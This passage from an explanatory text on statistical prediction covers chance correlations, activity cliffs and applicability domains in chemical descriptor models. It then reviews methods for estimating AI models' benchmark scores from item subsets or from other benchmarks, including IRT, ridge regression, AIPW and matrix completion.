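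Chance correlations were most frequent when the number of descriptors equalled the number of compounds. They became rarer as more descriptors were added, whereas in a search for the best few descriptors they become more common. This is probably because a component spreads its weight over all the descriptors, so any one descriptor that fits by chance has less influence as the number grows. With 21 compounds and the descriptors of CoMFA, a method that describes the forces around a molecule at many points in space, a cross-validated R² above 0.25 occurred by chance in less than 5 percent of trials.

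The drawback of this protection is that partial least squares missed a perfect relation with a few descriptors when the data also contained too many irrelevant ones. A chemist who expects two or three properties to matter may therefore do better by choosing descriptors carefully.

In Kubinyi's analysis of the Selwood data, partial least squares with all 53 descriptors and five components gave an R² of 0.86 but a q² of only 0.28. When he kept only the 11 descriptors that appear in the ten best three-descriptor equations, q² rose to 0.67. Removing irrelevant descriptors may have helped the method find a real relation. But he chose the 11 using the activities of all 31 compounds, and choosing them this way could also have raised q².

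### Activity cliffs

Some predictions fail even when nobody has tried many equations and kept one that fit by chance. Most descriptor models assume that similar compounds have similar activities. An *activity cliff* is a pair of compounds that violates this assumption by having nearly the same structure but very different activities. For example, adding a single methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) may stop a molecule from fitting into a protein's pocket.

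If two such compounds have log(1/C) values of 8 and 6, the second needs 100 times the concentration for the same effect. If their descriptors are almost the same, a smooth model must give them almost the same prediction. It could predict 7 for both and be wrong by a factor of ten on each. A nearest-neighbour model with only the first compound in its training data would predict 8 for the second and be wrong by a factor of 100.

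The model needs either more examples close to the cliff or a descriptor for the feature that causes it, such as the space available in the pocket. Adding other kinds of compounds wouldn't help. Cliffs also complicate the advice about outliers, because a chemist may learn the most from a compound with surprising activity.

### Compounds outside the applicability domain

The *applicability domain* is the range of compounds for which a model's predictions are considered reliable. A compound's distance from the training compounds affects how reliable its prediction is. Kubinyi's slides describe predictions inside the range as trivial, those at the edge as right half the time, and those outside as wrong. This oversimplifies, because activity cliffs occur well inside the range.

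One common measure of distance is leverage. For a single descriptor x and n training compounds, the leverage of a new compound is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the training average. The standard error of its prediction is s√(1 + h), where s is the typical size of the errors around the fitted line. Chemists often distrust a prediction if h exceeds 3(k + 1)/n. With 21 compounds and one descriptor, this limit is 0.29, and a compound reaches it about 2.2 standard deviations from the average. With several descriptors, the general version of leverage also detects unusual combinations, such as a heavy molecule with a small surface, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

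At the limit of 0.29, the formula makes the standard error only 13 percent larger than s. The error looks reassuringly small because the formula assumes that the same straight line continues outside the data. Activity often rises with log P only up to an optimum and then falls, as Cherkasov and colleagues describe. If all the training compounds lie below the optimum, the data will not show the decline. A straight line may fit them well, but it will predict ever higher activity past the optimum, where compounds in fact get weaker.

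### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Chemists usually make compounds in families, changing one part of a molecule at a time, so a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. Suppose 30 compounds form ten families of three, and a chemist holds out ten compounds at random. On average, about 91 percent of the held-out compounds will have at least one relative in the training set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, all of them will. A model can do well on either test by predicting that each compound has the same activity as its nearest relative, and still fail on compounds from an eleventh family, which have no relatives in the training set.

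Kubinyi's slides list redundant data and data from a rigorous experimental design among the problems of cross-validation. Redundant data can make the score too high, but the problem with a rigorous design is probably that the score can be too low. If a chemist has chosen every compound to represent a different combination of features, leaving one out removes information that no other compound supplies.

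Holding out whole families of compounds or splitting the data by date is a harder test than a random split. A split by date is also closer to how a drug project would use the model. Projects move towards new structures, and laboratories sometimes change how they measure activity, so a drop in accuracy over time may have several causes. A random split is still suitable if the chemist only wants to fill gaps in existing families. Some guidance recommends test compounds that resemble the training compounds, so that the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Passing such a test supports predictions only for similar compounds.

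### Principles for regulators, and models that work

Regulators want to use descriptor models to judge the toxicity of chemicals that nobody has tested. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for this purpose. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of what it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
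3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The fourth principle distinguishes fit from predictivity, which is the main lesson of the Selwood study. The principles set no numerical thresholds and don't explicitly require model builders to report how many descriptors they searched, although a full account of the algorithm should include that number.

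Some descriptor models do predict toxicity well. The 75 training cases in the comparison above were phenols, a class of related chemicals, and the model predicted their toxicity to a single-celled pond organism. It had an R² of 0.82 on 78 other phenols, and again when the two groups were exchanged. Across all 153 phenols, toxicity has a correlation of 0.88 with log P, a measure of how easily a chemical dissolves in fat rather than water. Log P alone would therefore explain about 78 percent of the variation, and the full equation with five descriptors explains 83 percent. The relation was also physically plausible, because chemicals that dissolve easily in fat enter cell membranes more readily. The larger sample, the strong correlation and the physical explanation made success much more likely than it was with 21 antimycin relatives and 53 candidate descriptors.

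Predicting log P itself is another success. Hansch and his colleague Fujita noticed that a side group often changes log P by the same amount in different molecules. Chemists could therefore estimate log P for an unfamiliar molecule by adding up the contributions of its parts. Cherkasov and colleagues say this is still one of the most common ways to calculate log P.

They also report several projects in which chemists tested the compounds that a model had ranked highest in a collection and found some with the desired activity. Most of their examples come from their own research, so the cases show that this approach can work but not how often it does. Picking out likely active compounds is also easier than predicting exact activities. If one compound in a hundred is active and a model's top hundred contain ten active ones, the search is ten times more productive than random testing, even if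 the model's predictions for individual compounds are poor.

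## Can a few test items predict a full benchmark score?

AI researchers also pick a few useful predictors from a long list when they use *benchmark prediction*, which estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from its results on a small subset of the items. The aim is to save computing. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that running one large language model on HELM, a collection of language tests, took 4,200 GPU hours. Benchmark prediction works well for models that resemble earlier ones, but for stronger models, most methods do worse than a simple average over randomly chosen items.

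### Choosing items and predicting the score

Benchmark prediction usually relies on *source models*, AI models with known results on every item. A *target model* is tested on only some of the items, called the *core set*. The analyst first chooses the core set and then finds a rule for estimating the full score from the results on it. The source models' results can guide both steps, so both can overfit to those models.

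The aim is only to match the score on one benchmark, so even a perfect prediction would include any luck in the choice of that benchmark's items.

The simplest method is to draw n items at random and use the target model's average score on them as the estimate. This requires no source models. If the full score is 60 percent, 50 random items give a standard error of about 6.9 points, or slightly less on a small benchmark, where 50 items are a larger share of the total.

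Part of this error affects all AI models alike, because a core set that happens to be easy is easy for most of them. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the typical size of this shared error:

s = c σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Here M is the number of AI models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. The factor c is close to 1/√n on a large benchmark and falls to zero when the core set includes every item. With a core set of 50 of the 1,000 items, a σ of 0.49 and a ρ of 0.3, the shared error is about 3.7 points, even with hundreds of AI models.

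This error also shows up in the source models' scores. If the source models average five points higher on the core set than on the full benchmark, the target model's core-set score is probably about five points too high as well. Most of the more elaborate methods use this kind of information.

### Clusters of items

A method called Anchor Points looks for items that can stand in for many others. In the version that Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted for general use, each item has a profile, which is the list of source models that passed and failed it. The analyst groups items with similar profiles into clusters and puts the most central item of each cluster in the core set. The estimate is a weighted average,

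estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the target model passes item i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the share of the benchmark's items in that item's cluster. Suppose three clusters contain 500, 300 and 200 items. A target model that passes the central items of the first and third clusters gets an estimate of 0.70.

The method assumes that when source models pass or fail two items together, a new model will too. With few source models, two items can have the same pattern of passes and fails by chance. Ten source models allow only 1,024 patterns, so many of the 12,032 questions in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro must share a pattern with other questions.

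Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, tested Anchor Points with ten source models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average error of Anchor Points was 13.3 points with 10 items and 14.4 points with 50, while the error of the random-sample mean fell from 8.7 points to 3.7. Error due to chance in the choice of items should shrink as the core set grows, so the Anchor Points estimate was probably biased. One likely reason is that the method uses a single item to represent a whole cluster. If source models pass the items in a cluster 80 percent of the time, the most central item may be one that nearly all of them pass.

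### Item response theory

*Item response theory* comes from the study of human examinations, such as the SAT. It explains each result by the ability of the person or AI model and the properties of the item. In the version that Maia Polo and colleagues use, the probability that AI model l passes item i is

pᵢₗ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢθₗ + βᵢ))

θₗ is the AI model's ability, βᵢ reflects the item's difficulty, and αᵢ measures how strongly success on the item depends on ability. If α and β are both 1, an AI model with an ability of 1 passes half the time, and one with an ability of 3 passes 88 percent of the time. With several kinds of ability, α and θ become lists of numbers, and their products are added up.

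The analyst first estimates α and β for every item from the source models' results. The target model's results on the core set then determine its θ, and the formula gives its chance of passing each item that it didn't try. For a benchmark of N items, the estimated full score is

(passes on the core set + sum of pᵢₗ over all other items) / N

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, a core set of 100 questions directly contributes less than 1 percent of this sum. Nearly all the rest comes from the fitted curves, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimate gets worse if those curves are inaccurate. Their preferred method, GP-IRT, therefore combines this estimate with one based on clustering. GP-IRT also clusters items by their α and β values instead of their raw profiles, which should make the clusters less sensitive to individual source models.

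Maia Polo and colleagues reported an average error of about two points with 100 items per test. On MMLU, the error was 1.9 points when the held-out AI models were those released within a period of about three weeks. Holding out models by release date is a harder test than holding them out at random, although newer models are not always stronger.

### Ridge regression

Regression skips the individual items and predicts the full score directly. Each source model is a case, its full score y is the outcome, and its results x₁ to xₙ on the core-set items are the predictors:

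ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

With 30 source models and 50 items, there are more weights than cases. Many different sets of weights then reproduce the 30 known scores exactly, and ordinary least squares has no basis for choosing among them. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty for large weights and minimizes

Σ(yₗ − ŷₗ)² + λ Σwᵢ²

The positive constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all variables are measured from their averages, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of core-set results and I is the identity matrix. When items outnumber source models, XᵀX has no inverse, but adding λ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

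Suppose each source model either passed both items A and B or failed both. Weights of 0.02 and 0.02 then fit the source models as well as weights of 1.04 and −1.00, because both pairs add up to 0.04. For a target model that passes A and fails B, the first pair adds 2 points to the prediction and the second adds 104. The penalty rules out the second pair because its squared weights add up to 2.08, compared with 0.0008 for the first.

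The analyst usually chooses λ by cross-validation on the source models. A large λ pulls every prediction towards the source models' average score. This protects against noise when the target model is similar to the source models, but it can cause large errors when the target model is much stronger than they are.

### Results for similar and stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 83 to 448 AI models per benchmark. Each target model answered only 50 items. In the first test, a random three quarters of the AI models were source models and the rest were target models. In the second, the lowest-scoring half were source models and the top 30 percent were target models. The second test requires *extrapolation*, predicting cases outside the range used for fitting.

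The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the change relative to the random-sample mean in brackets. (The changes are averages over benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the errors.)

| Method | Similar target models | Stronger target models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random core set | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on a random core set | 2.9 (−37%) | 13.6 (+203%) |
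| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random core sets | 2.7 (−42%) | 12.8 (+185%) |
| Lasso | 3.6 (−22%) | 16.6 (+281%) |
| Joint optimization of core set and weights | 3.0 (−36%) | 8.2 (+86%) |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 (−21%) | 14.9 (+225%) |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 (+4%) | 5.6 (+22%) |
| Anchor Points with linear regression | 3.6 (−21%) | 13.4 (+211%) |
| Item response theory | 3.5 (−25%) | 5.1 (+16%) |
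| GP-IRT | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.7 (+5%) |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 (−30%) | 4.0 (−13%) |

Lasso is a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so fitting it determines both the core set and the weights. Principal component analysis uses a few patterns shared across the AI models to fill in the missing results.

When the target models were similar to the source models, ridge regression on a random core set reduced the error by about 37 percent. Searching through 10,000 core sets for the best one lowered the error by only another 0.2 points. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that choosing the items matters much less than learning how core-set results relate to the full score.

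When the target models were stronger, nine of the ten alternatives did worse on average than the random-sample mean. Even the extensive search did worse on all 19 benchmarks. The random-sample mean stayed about as accurate because it doesn't depend on source models.

Part of the problem is that the regression pulls predictions towards the source models' average. If that average is 40 percent and each prediction moves two fifths of the way towards it, a target model with a true score of 80 percent will get a prediction of 64 percent. More items should reduce this effect, but with 200 items the average error of ridge regression was still 11.1 points. The weights were probably also wrong for strong models, since they came from items that distinguish between weak models, and a strong model may pass nearly all of those. Item response theory was less affected, perhaps because its formula allows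 a target model's ability to exceed that of every source model.

Similarity also mattered in the first test. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how much more often a target model and a source model were both right or both wrong than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Nearly every method except the random-sample mean tended to make worse predictions for target models that agreed less with the source models. A method with a low average error can therefore still make large errors on the most unusual AI models.

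An evaluator could also run more items. In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's averages for stronger target models, the random-sample mean had an error of 3.1 points with 100 items, while the best alternative had an error of 4.0 with 50. For similar target models, the random-sample mean had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while ridge regression on a random core set had an error of only 2.9 with 50. The result for similar models contradicts their claim that the random-sample mean beats every other method, even for similar models, if it gets twice as many items.

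### The corrected estimator

Only *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt borrowed from other areas of statistics, beat the random-sample mean in both tests. It starts with the target model's average on a random core set and uses predictions only to correct that average when the set is unusually easy or hard.

The predictions come from a separate ridge regression for each target model. The items in the core set are now the cases, and the source models' results on each item are the predictors. The regression can then predict the target model's result on every item in the benchmark. With n core-set items out of N, the estimate is

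estimate = ȳ_core + ((N − n) / N) × (p̄_rest − p̄_core)

where ȳ_core is the target model's actual accuracy on the core set, and p̄_core and p̄_rest are its average predicted accuracy on the core set and on the remaining items.

Suppose the core set has 50 of 1,000 items and the target model gets 60 percent of them right. Its predicted accuracy is 0.58 on the core set and 0.66 on the other 950 items. The predictions therefore indicate that the core set was eight points harder than the rest, and the estimate becomes

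0.60 + 0.95 × (0.66 − 0.58) = 0.676

The basic estimator from item response theory is simpler. It combines the 50 actual results with the 950 predictions, which gives 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.657. The two estimates differ because the corrected estimator assumes that the predictions are two points too low on the other items, as they were on the core set.

If every prediction were 20 points higher, the simpler estimate would rise to 0.847. The corrected estimate would stay at 0.676, because adding the same amount to p̄_core and p̄_rest does not change their difference.

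Even when the predictions are wrong in less regular ways, the estimate approaches the full score as the core set grows, a property statisticians call *consistency*. Because the core set is a random sample, the average prediction on it approaches the average prediction on the remaining items, however bad the predictions are. The correction therefore shrinks towards zero, while the actual accuracy on the core set approaches the full score. Consistency is a weaker guarantee with only 50 items, partly because the regression was fitted to the same 50 results that it helps to correct.

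The correction helps more when the predictions are better. It can remove up to ρ² / (1 + n/N) of the variance of the random-sample mean, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual results across items. With 50 of 1,000 items, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the standard error by about 27 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 by about 13 percent. The measured improvements were 30 percent for similar target models and 13 percent for stronger ones. With 200 items, they fell to 12 percent and 2 percent, partly because some of the benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so few were left to predict.

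Bad predictions can make the result less precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a closely related correction and applies it to data on deforestation. With a deliberately poor predictor, the corrected method needed 40 measured cases to detect an effect that the classical method detected with 35. Ridge regression limits this risk because a strong penalty makes the predictions nearly equal, which shrinks the correction almost to zero.

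### Does a better choice of items help?

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that regression is the right tool but find more value in choosing the items. They treat items as predictors and select them with mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance). This method starts with the item whose results best predict the full score, then adds items one at a time, preferring those that are informative about the full score but overlap little with those already chosen. They then predict the full score with a form of ridge regression that also considers pairs of items, so passing both items in a pair can count for more or less than the sum of the two.

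With 30 source models and core sets containing 10 percent of the items, this method had an average error of 1.5 points on seven benchmarks. The random-sample mean had an error of 2.8 points, and GP-IRT had an error of 1.9. The best of 10,000 random core sets, with the same kind of regression, also had an error of 1.9 points, so the choice of items made a difference.

The advantage disappears when there are very few source models. When Bowyer and colleagues used only 15, mRMR did poorly at identifying the informative items, and GP-IRT, which chooses a broad mix of items, gave lower errors. Chance correlations are a likely reason, since with 15 source models about one in twenty items unrelated to the full score would still show a correlation with it beyond ±0.51. The benefit of their regression also shrank as the number of source models fell relative to the size of the core set.

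Ling and colleagues use source models more sparingly. Their method, BestRand, draws many random core sets and keeps the one on which a few source models' average scores best match their averages over a larger pool of items. The target model's estimated score is still its plain average on that core set. On 44 text benchmarks, with core sets ranging from 2 to 50 percent of the items, BestRand had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the random-sample mean, 3.7 for the tinyBenchmarks method and 6.5 for Anchor Points. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, BestRand had an error of 5.4 points and the random-sample mean 6.1. Ling and colleagues point out that most random core sets work well but a few produce much larger errors, which BestRand is mainly meant to avoid.

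### Testing only the strongest models

Bowyer and colleagues then tested the same methods on only the top 30 percent of AI models, using 30 source models chosen from either the bottom 70 percent or the bottom half. Choosing from the bottom 70 percent is closer to ordinary practice, because a developer with a new AI model usually has results for the strongest earlier ones. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

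| Method | Similar target models | Top 30%, sources from bottom 70% | Top 30%, sources from bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression on items and pairs | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| GP-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Mean of a random core set | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The method that was most accurate when the target models were similar to the source models was the least accurate of these four when the targets were stronger. This was true even when the source models could come from anywhere below the top group. The corrected estimator had the lowest error in both harder tests, but its margin over the random-sample mean was small enough to be due to chance.

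mRMR's advantage in ranking models also reversed. For similar target models, it put about 8 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12 percent for the random-sample mean. With source models from the bottom half, mRMR got 24 percent of pairs wrong, while the random-sample mean stayed at 12 percent. Evaluators therefore can't rely on mRMR even if they only want to know which of two strong models is better.

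AI models from an unfamiliar developer were much less of a problem. Bowyer and colleagues held out five model families one at a time, including Google's and Meta's, and the average error of mRMR stayed at 1.5 points. The remaining source models still covered a wide range of scores, so most of the held-out models probably had source models of similar strength. The test provides little evidence about how accurate mRMR would be for a new developer's first AI model if that model outscored all the others.

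## Can scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few benchmark scores may be enough to estimate the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) analyzes published scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks and finds that two numbers per model capture most of the differences in their scores. Given five of a newer model's scores, the paper's method typically predicted the others to within about five points. The method is less accurate for unusual models, and it can't predict scores on a benchmark until some models have been tested on it.

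### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos arranged the scores in a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Only 23 percent of the cells contain a score. Statisticians call filling in the empty cells *matrix completion*. It can work if the table has *low rank*, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same few patterns.

Here is an invented table with two patterns:

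| AI model | Level | Lean | Maths | Coding | Science | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 70 | −10 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| C | ? | ? | 80 | 40 | ? | ? |

Each score equals the model's level plus the product of its lean and the benchmark's weight. The weights are 1 for maths, −1 for coding, 0.5 for science and −0.5 for office tasks. Model C's level plus its lean equals its maths score of 80, and its level minus its lean equals its coding score of 40, so its level is 60 and its lean is 20. This gives missing scores of 70 in science and 50 in office tasks. The maths score alone would not have been enough, because a strong model and an average one that leans towards maths could both score 80.

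With real data, the analyst has to estimate the weights as well, from noisy scores. BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed, first converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 100, and then puts all benchmarks on a standard scale. Its prediction for model m on benchmark b is

x̂ = (average of m) + (average of b) − (overall average) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

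Each model has two u values, and each benchmark has two v values. BenchPress fits them by minimizing the squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty on large values, much like the one in ridge regression. It estimates about 650 numbers from 2,604 scores.

Two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also examined blocks of the table without any gaps, and there two factors explained over 90 percent of the variation between models:

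| AI models in the block | Benchmarks in the block | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 95.9% |

These blocks are small. The scores of six models can vary in only five independent ways, so two factors would explain about two thirds of the variation even in random numbers. The shares explained in the real scores are clearly higher, but each covers at most 13 benchmarks.

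The tests on hidden scores are better evidence. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. BenchPress also beat simple guessing on two independent collections of scores, though on one, HELM, it only reduced the error from 4.1 points to 2.9.

The first factor looks like general capability, since scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second roughly separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, also report low rank in the scores of models that process images. In their table of 30 models and 18 task categories, five factors account for 97.6 percent of the sum of squares.

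### Predicting newer models

Predicting randomly hidden cells is an easy test for benchmarks, as it is for items, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a harder test on 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models with earlier release dates, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

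The median error reported for ten revealed scores is too low, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so with ten revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions. This helps explain its reported error of 0.5 points. A typical model in the test had 34 scores, and about 70 percent of its real predictions would have larger errors than the reported median.

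Three of the 27 models had more than 60 scores, so ten zeros affected their median errors less. Those medians were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points with ten known scores, and between 4.7 and 7.0 with five. Extra scores did help, but the improvement was smaller than in the headline figures.

Choosing the known benchmarks carefully also seems to help. The best five that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found gave a median error of 3.93 points across the whole table. They warn that they chose the five using the same table, so this is not a held-out result.

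These tests can only cover published scores. Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out disappointing ones. A method that predicts published scores well could therefore overestimate the missing scores, which are the ones an evaluator wants to predict.

### Near-perfect correlations from five models

Scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99 in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against concluding that one predicts the other. Only five models, all of them strong, had scores on both. Whichever model was strongest overall tended to score highest on both tests, as it would on almost any pair.

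Searching for the strongest pairs can also inflate the correlations. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the most strongly correlated other benchmark among those sharing at least five models with it. The median of these best correlations was 0.97. Even among 132 unrelated candidates, the strongest correlation would typically reach about 0.97 with five shared models and about 0.75 with 12. Many of the pairs share only 5 to 12 models, so some of the best matches probably reflect chance rather than redundancy.

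This means an evaluator shouldn't drop a benchmark because of one impressive correlation, but it doesn't undermine BenchPress, which fits all the benchmarks together and predicted hidden scores well.

### Where the predictions fail

BenchPress's errors varied about fortyfold between models. It did worse on low-scoring models, models with few known scores, and models that don't reason step by step before answering. It also did worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most similar to the one they were predicting. They concluded that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found the same problem when predicting full scores from a few items.

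The age of the models used for fitting also matters. Predictions for the newest third of the models were worse when fitted to data from the oldest third than to data from the middle third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say a different method would suit a new model that is stronger than every model in the table.

Some benchmarks were harder to predict than others, mainly those with widely spread scores, few tested models or no closely correlated benchmark. Removing all other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference to prediction accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a mathematics test is the best predictor of another mathematics test.

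Individual predictions can be far off even when the median error is small. BenchPress's 90 percent prediction intervals averaged about 27 points wide, too wide to settle most comparisons between leading models. It ranked pairs of models correctly 84 percent of the time when their true scores differed at all, and 92 percent of the time when they differed by at least five points.

### A correlation that changes sign

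The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about long stories. The correlation was −0.635 among 188 models selected from a public leaderboard, but about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on that leaderboard.

Differences in model size can reverse the correlation between scores on two benchmarks. Suppose small models score about 20 on both a mathematics test and a story test, and large models score about 60 on both, but within each group the models that are best at mathematics are slightly worse at stories. The correlation is then negative within each group but positive across all the models, because larger models do better on both tests. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

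Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of sizes in the two panels, but their figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, adjusting for size should make the two correlations similar. The adjustment lowered the leaderboard correlation to +0.32 but left the correlation among the 188 models almost unchanged at −0.625. The leaderboard correlation was also positive in all seven subgroups they checked, including some defined by size.

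The 188 models were those with detailed public results, and well-known models are over-represented among them, which probably matters too. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection and training style may both affect the correlation. For example, if models tend to become well known by excelling at either mathematics or stories, the selection itself could produce a negative correlation.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 188 models runs from −0.71 to −0.54, so the negative correlation isn't explained by a small sample. But the interval comes from resampling the same 188 models, which can't correct for how they were selected. An analyst who used them to predict MuSR scores from MATH scores would have got the direction of the relationship wrong for the leaderboard as a whole.

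Other relationships between benchmarks are much more stable. Scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.96 in both panels and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the seven subgroups.

### Wide and narrow panels

The range of ability in a panel affects correlations even if the relation between the benchmarks stays the same. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a separate, benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 8 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across the panel, the correlation between two benchmarks is

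20² / (20² + 8²) = 0.86

Among leading models, where general ability might vary by only 5 points, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.28. The typical error when predicting one score from the other is about 11 points in the panel that includes weak models and 9 points among leading models alone. So the high correlation comes from including weak models and doesn't make predictions for strong models more precise.

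The apparent number of factors changes with the panel too. Sha and Zhao measure it as

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

where σᵢ² is proportional to the variation that factor i explains. If k factors explain equal shares, the result is k. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks it was 1.7. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suspect that the top models had more varied kinds of training. A single general factor would then describe the leading models less well than those just below them.

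### Predicting science scores from coding scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, provides a simpler test with just two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of software tasks, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten developers, the fitted line was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

with a correlation of 0.72. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts 87.9 on GPQA, and its actual score was 91.3.

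For a new model, the 95 percent prediction interval is ±16.2 points. Without the SWE-bench score, guessing the panel's average GPQA score would give an interval of about ±23 points, so the coding score helps, but only moderately. (Amin gives the slope a 95 percent margin of ±0.08. That looks like one standard error, because a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models implies a margin of about ±0.18.)

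Five models released after the data were collected all fell within the prediction interval. This is external validation, but a weak test, because an interval that covered only 80 percent of new models would still contain all five about a third of the time. The interval is also so wide that a strong model would be unlikely to fall outside it. For a SWE-bench score of 80, it runs from 71 to 104, and its upper end exceeds the maximum possible score.

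In a more demanding test, Amin left out four developers in turn and predicted their models' scores from those of all the other developers' models, with an average error of 9.2 points. By a rough calculation, always guessing the panel's average would do about as well. The errors ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic, whose models tended to score lower on GPQA than their coding scores would suggest.

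Amin also fitted separate lines for individual developers. Each extra point on SWE-bench was associated with 1.15 extra points on GPQA for Google's models, but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Amin attributes the difference to how the companies train their models, but each line is based on only a handful of releases, so much of the difference could be noise.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

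Leaderboards have started to include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests. If these measured a distinct ability, scores on general benchmarks would predict them poorly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this in two ways and got different results. The data cover 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations (AI models at particular reasoning settings). The main analyses use the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

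In the structural test, Zhu used *parallel analysis* to check whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than nearly all the factors found in random data of the same shape. Only one factor passed, so there was no separate economic factor.

Zhu tested whether several factors predict scores on economic benchmarks better than one factor does. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, re-estimating the factors within each fold so that the held-out scores could not influence them. With ridge regression, the mean squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055). The scores are standardized to a variance of 1, so the gain is about 4 percent of the variance. With methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall,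 one factor predicted better than three.

The results are compatible, because a factor can be too weak to distinguish from noise and still improve predictions slightly. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one factor did. Zhu therefore concludes that the whole set of benchmarks measures more than one thing, but that the economic benchmarks are not distinct from the rest.

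In the predictive test, the predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test. Several configurations can also share the same model, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### Scores on a new kind of task

A shared factor supports a modest prediction about a new benchmark: models that do well on existing ones will probably do well on it too. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the general factor. But these are benchmarks that people chose to build and report, and a new kind of task may differ from all of them. (Correlations with safety scores, for example, need their own evidence.)

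The general factor can't supply the actual scores. BenchPress needs an average and two v values for each benchmark, and it can't estimate them before any model has taken the test. In the invented table, model C has a level of 60 and a lean of 20, but we can't predict its score on a fifth benchmark without knowing how hard that benchmark is and which way it leans.

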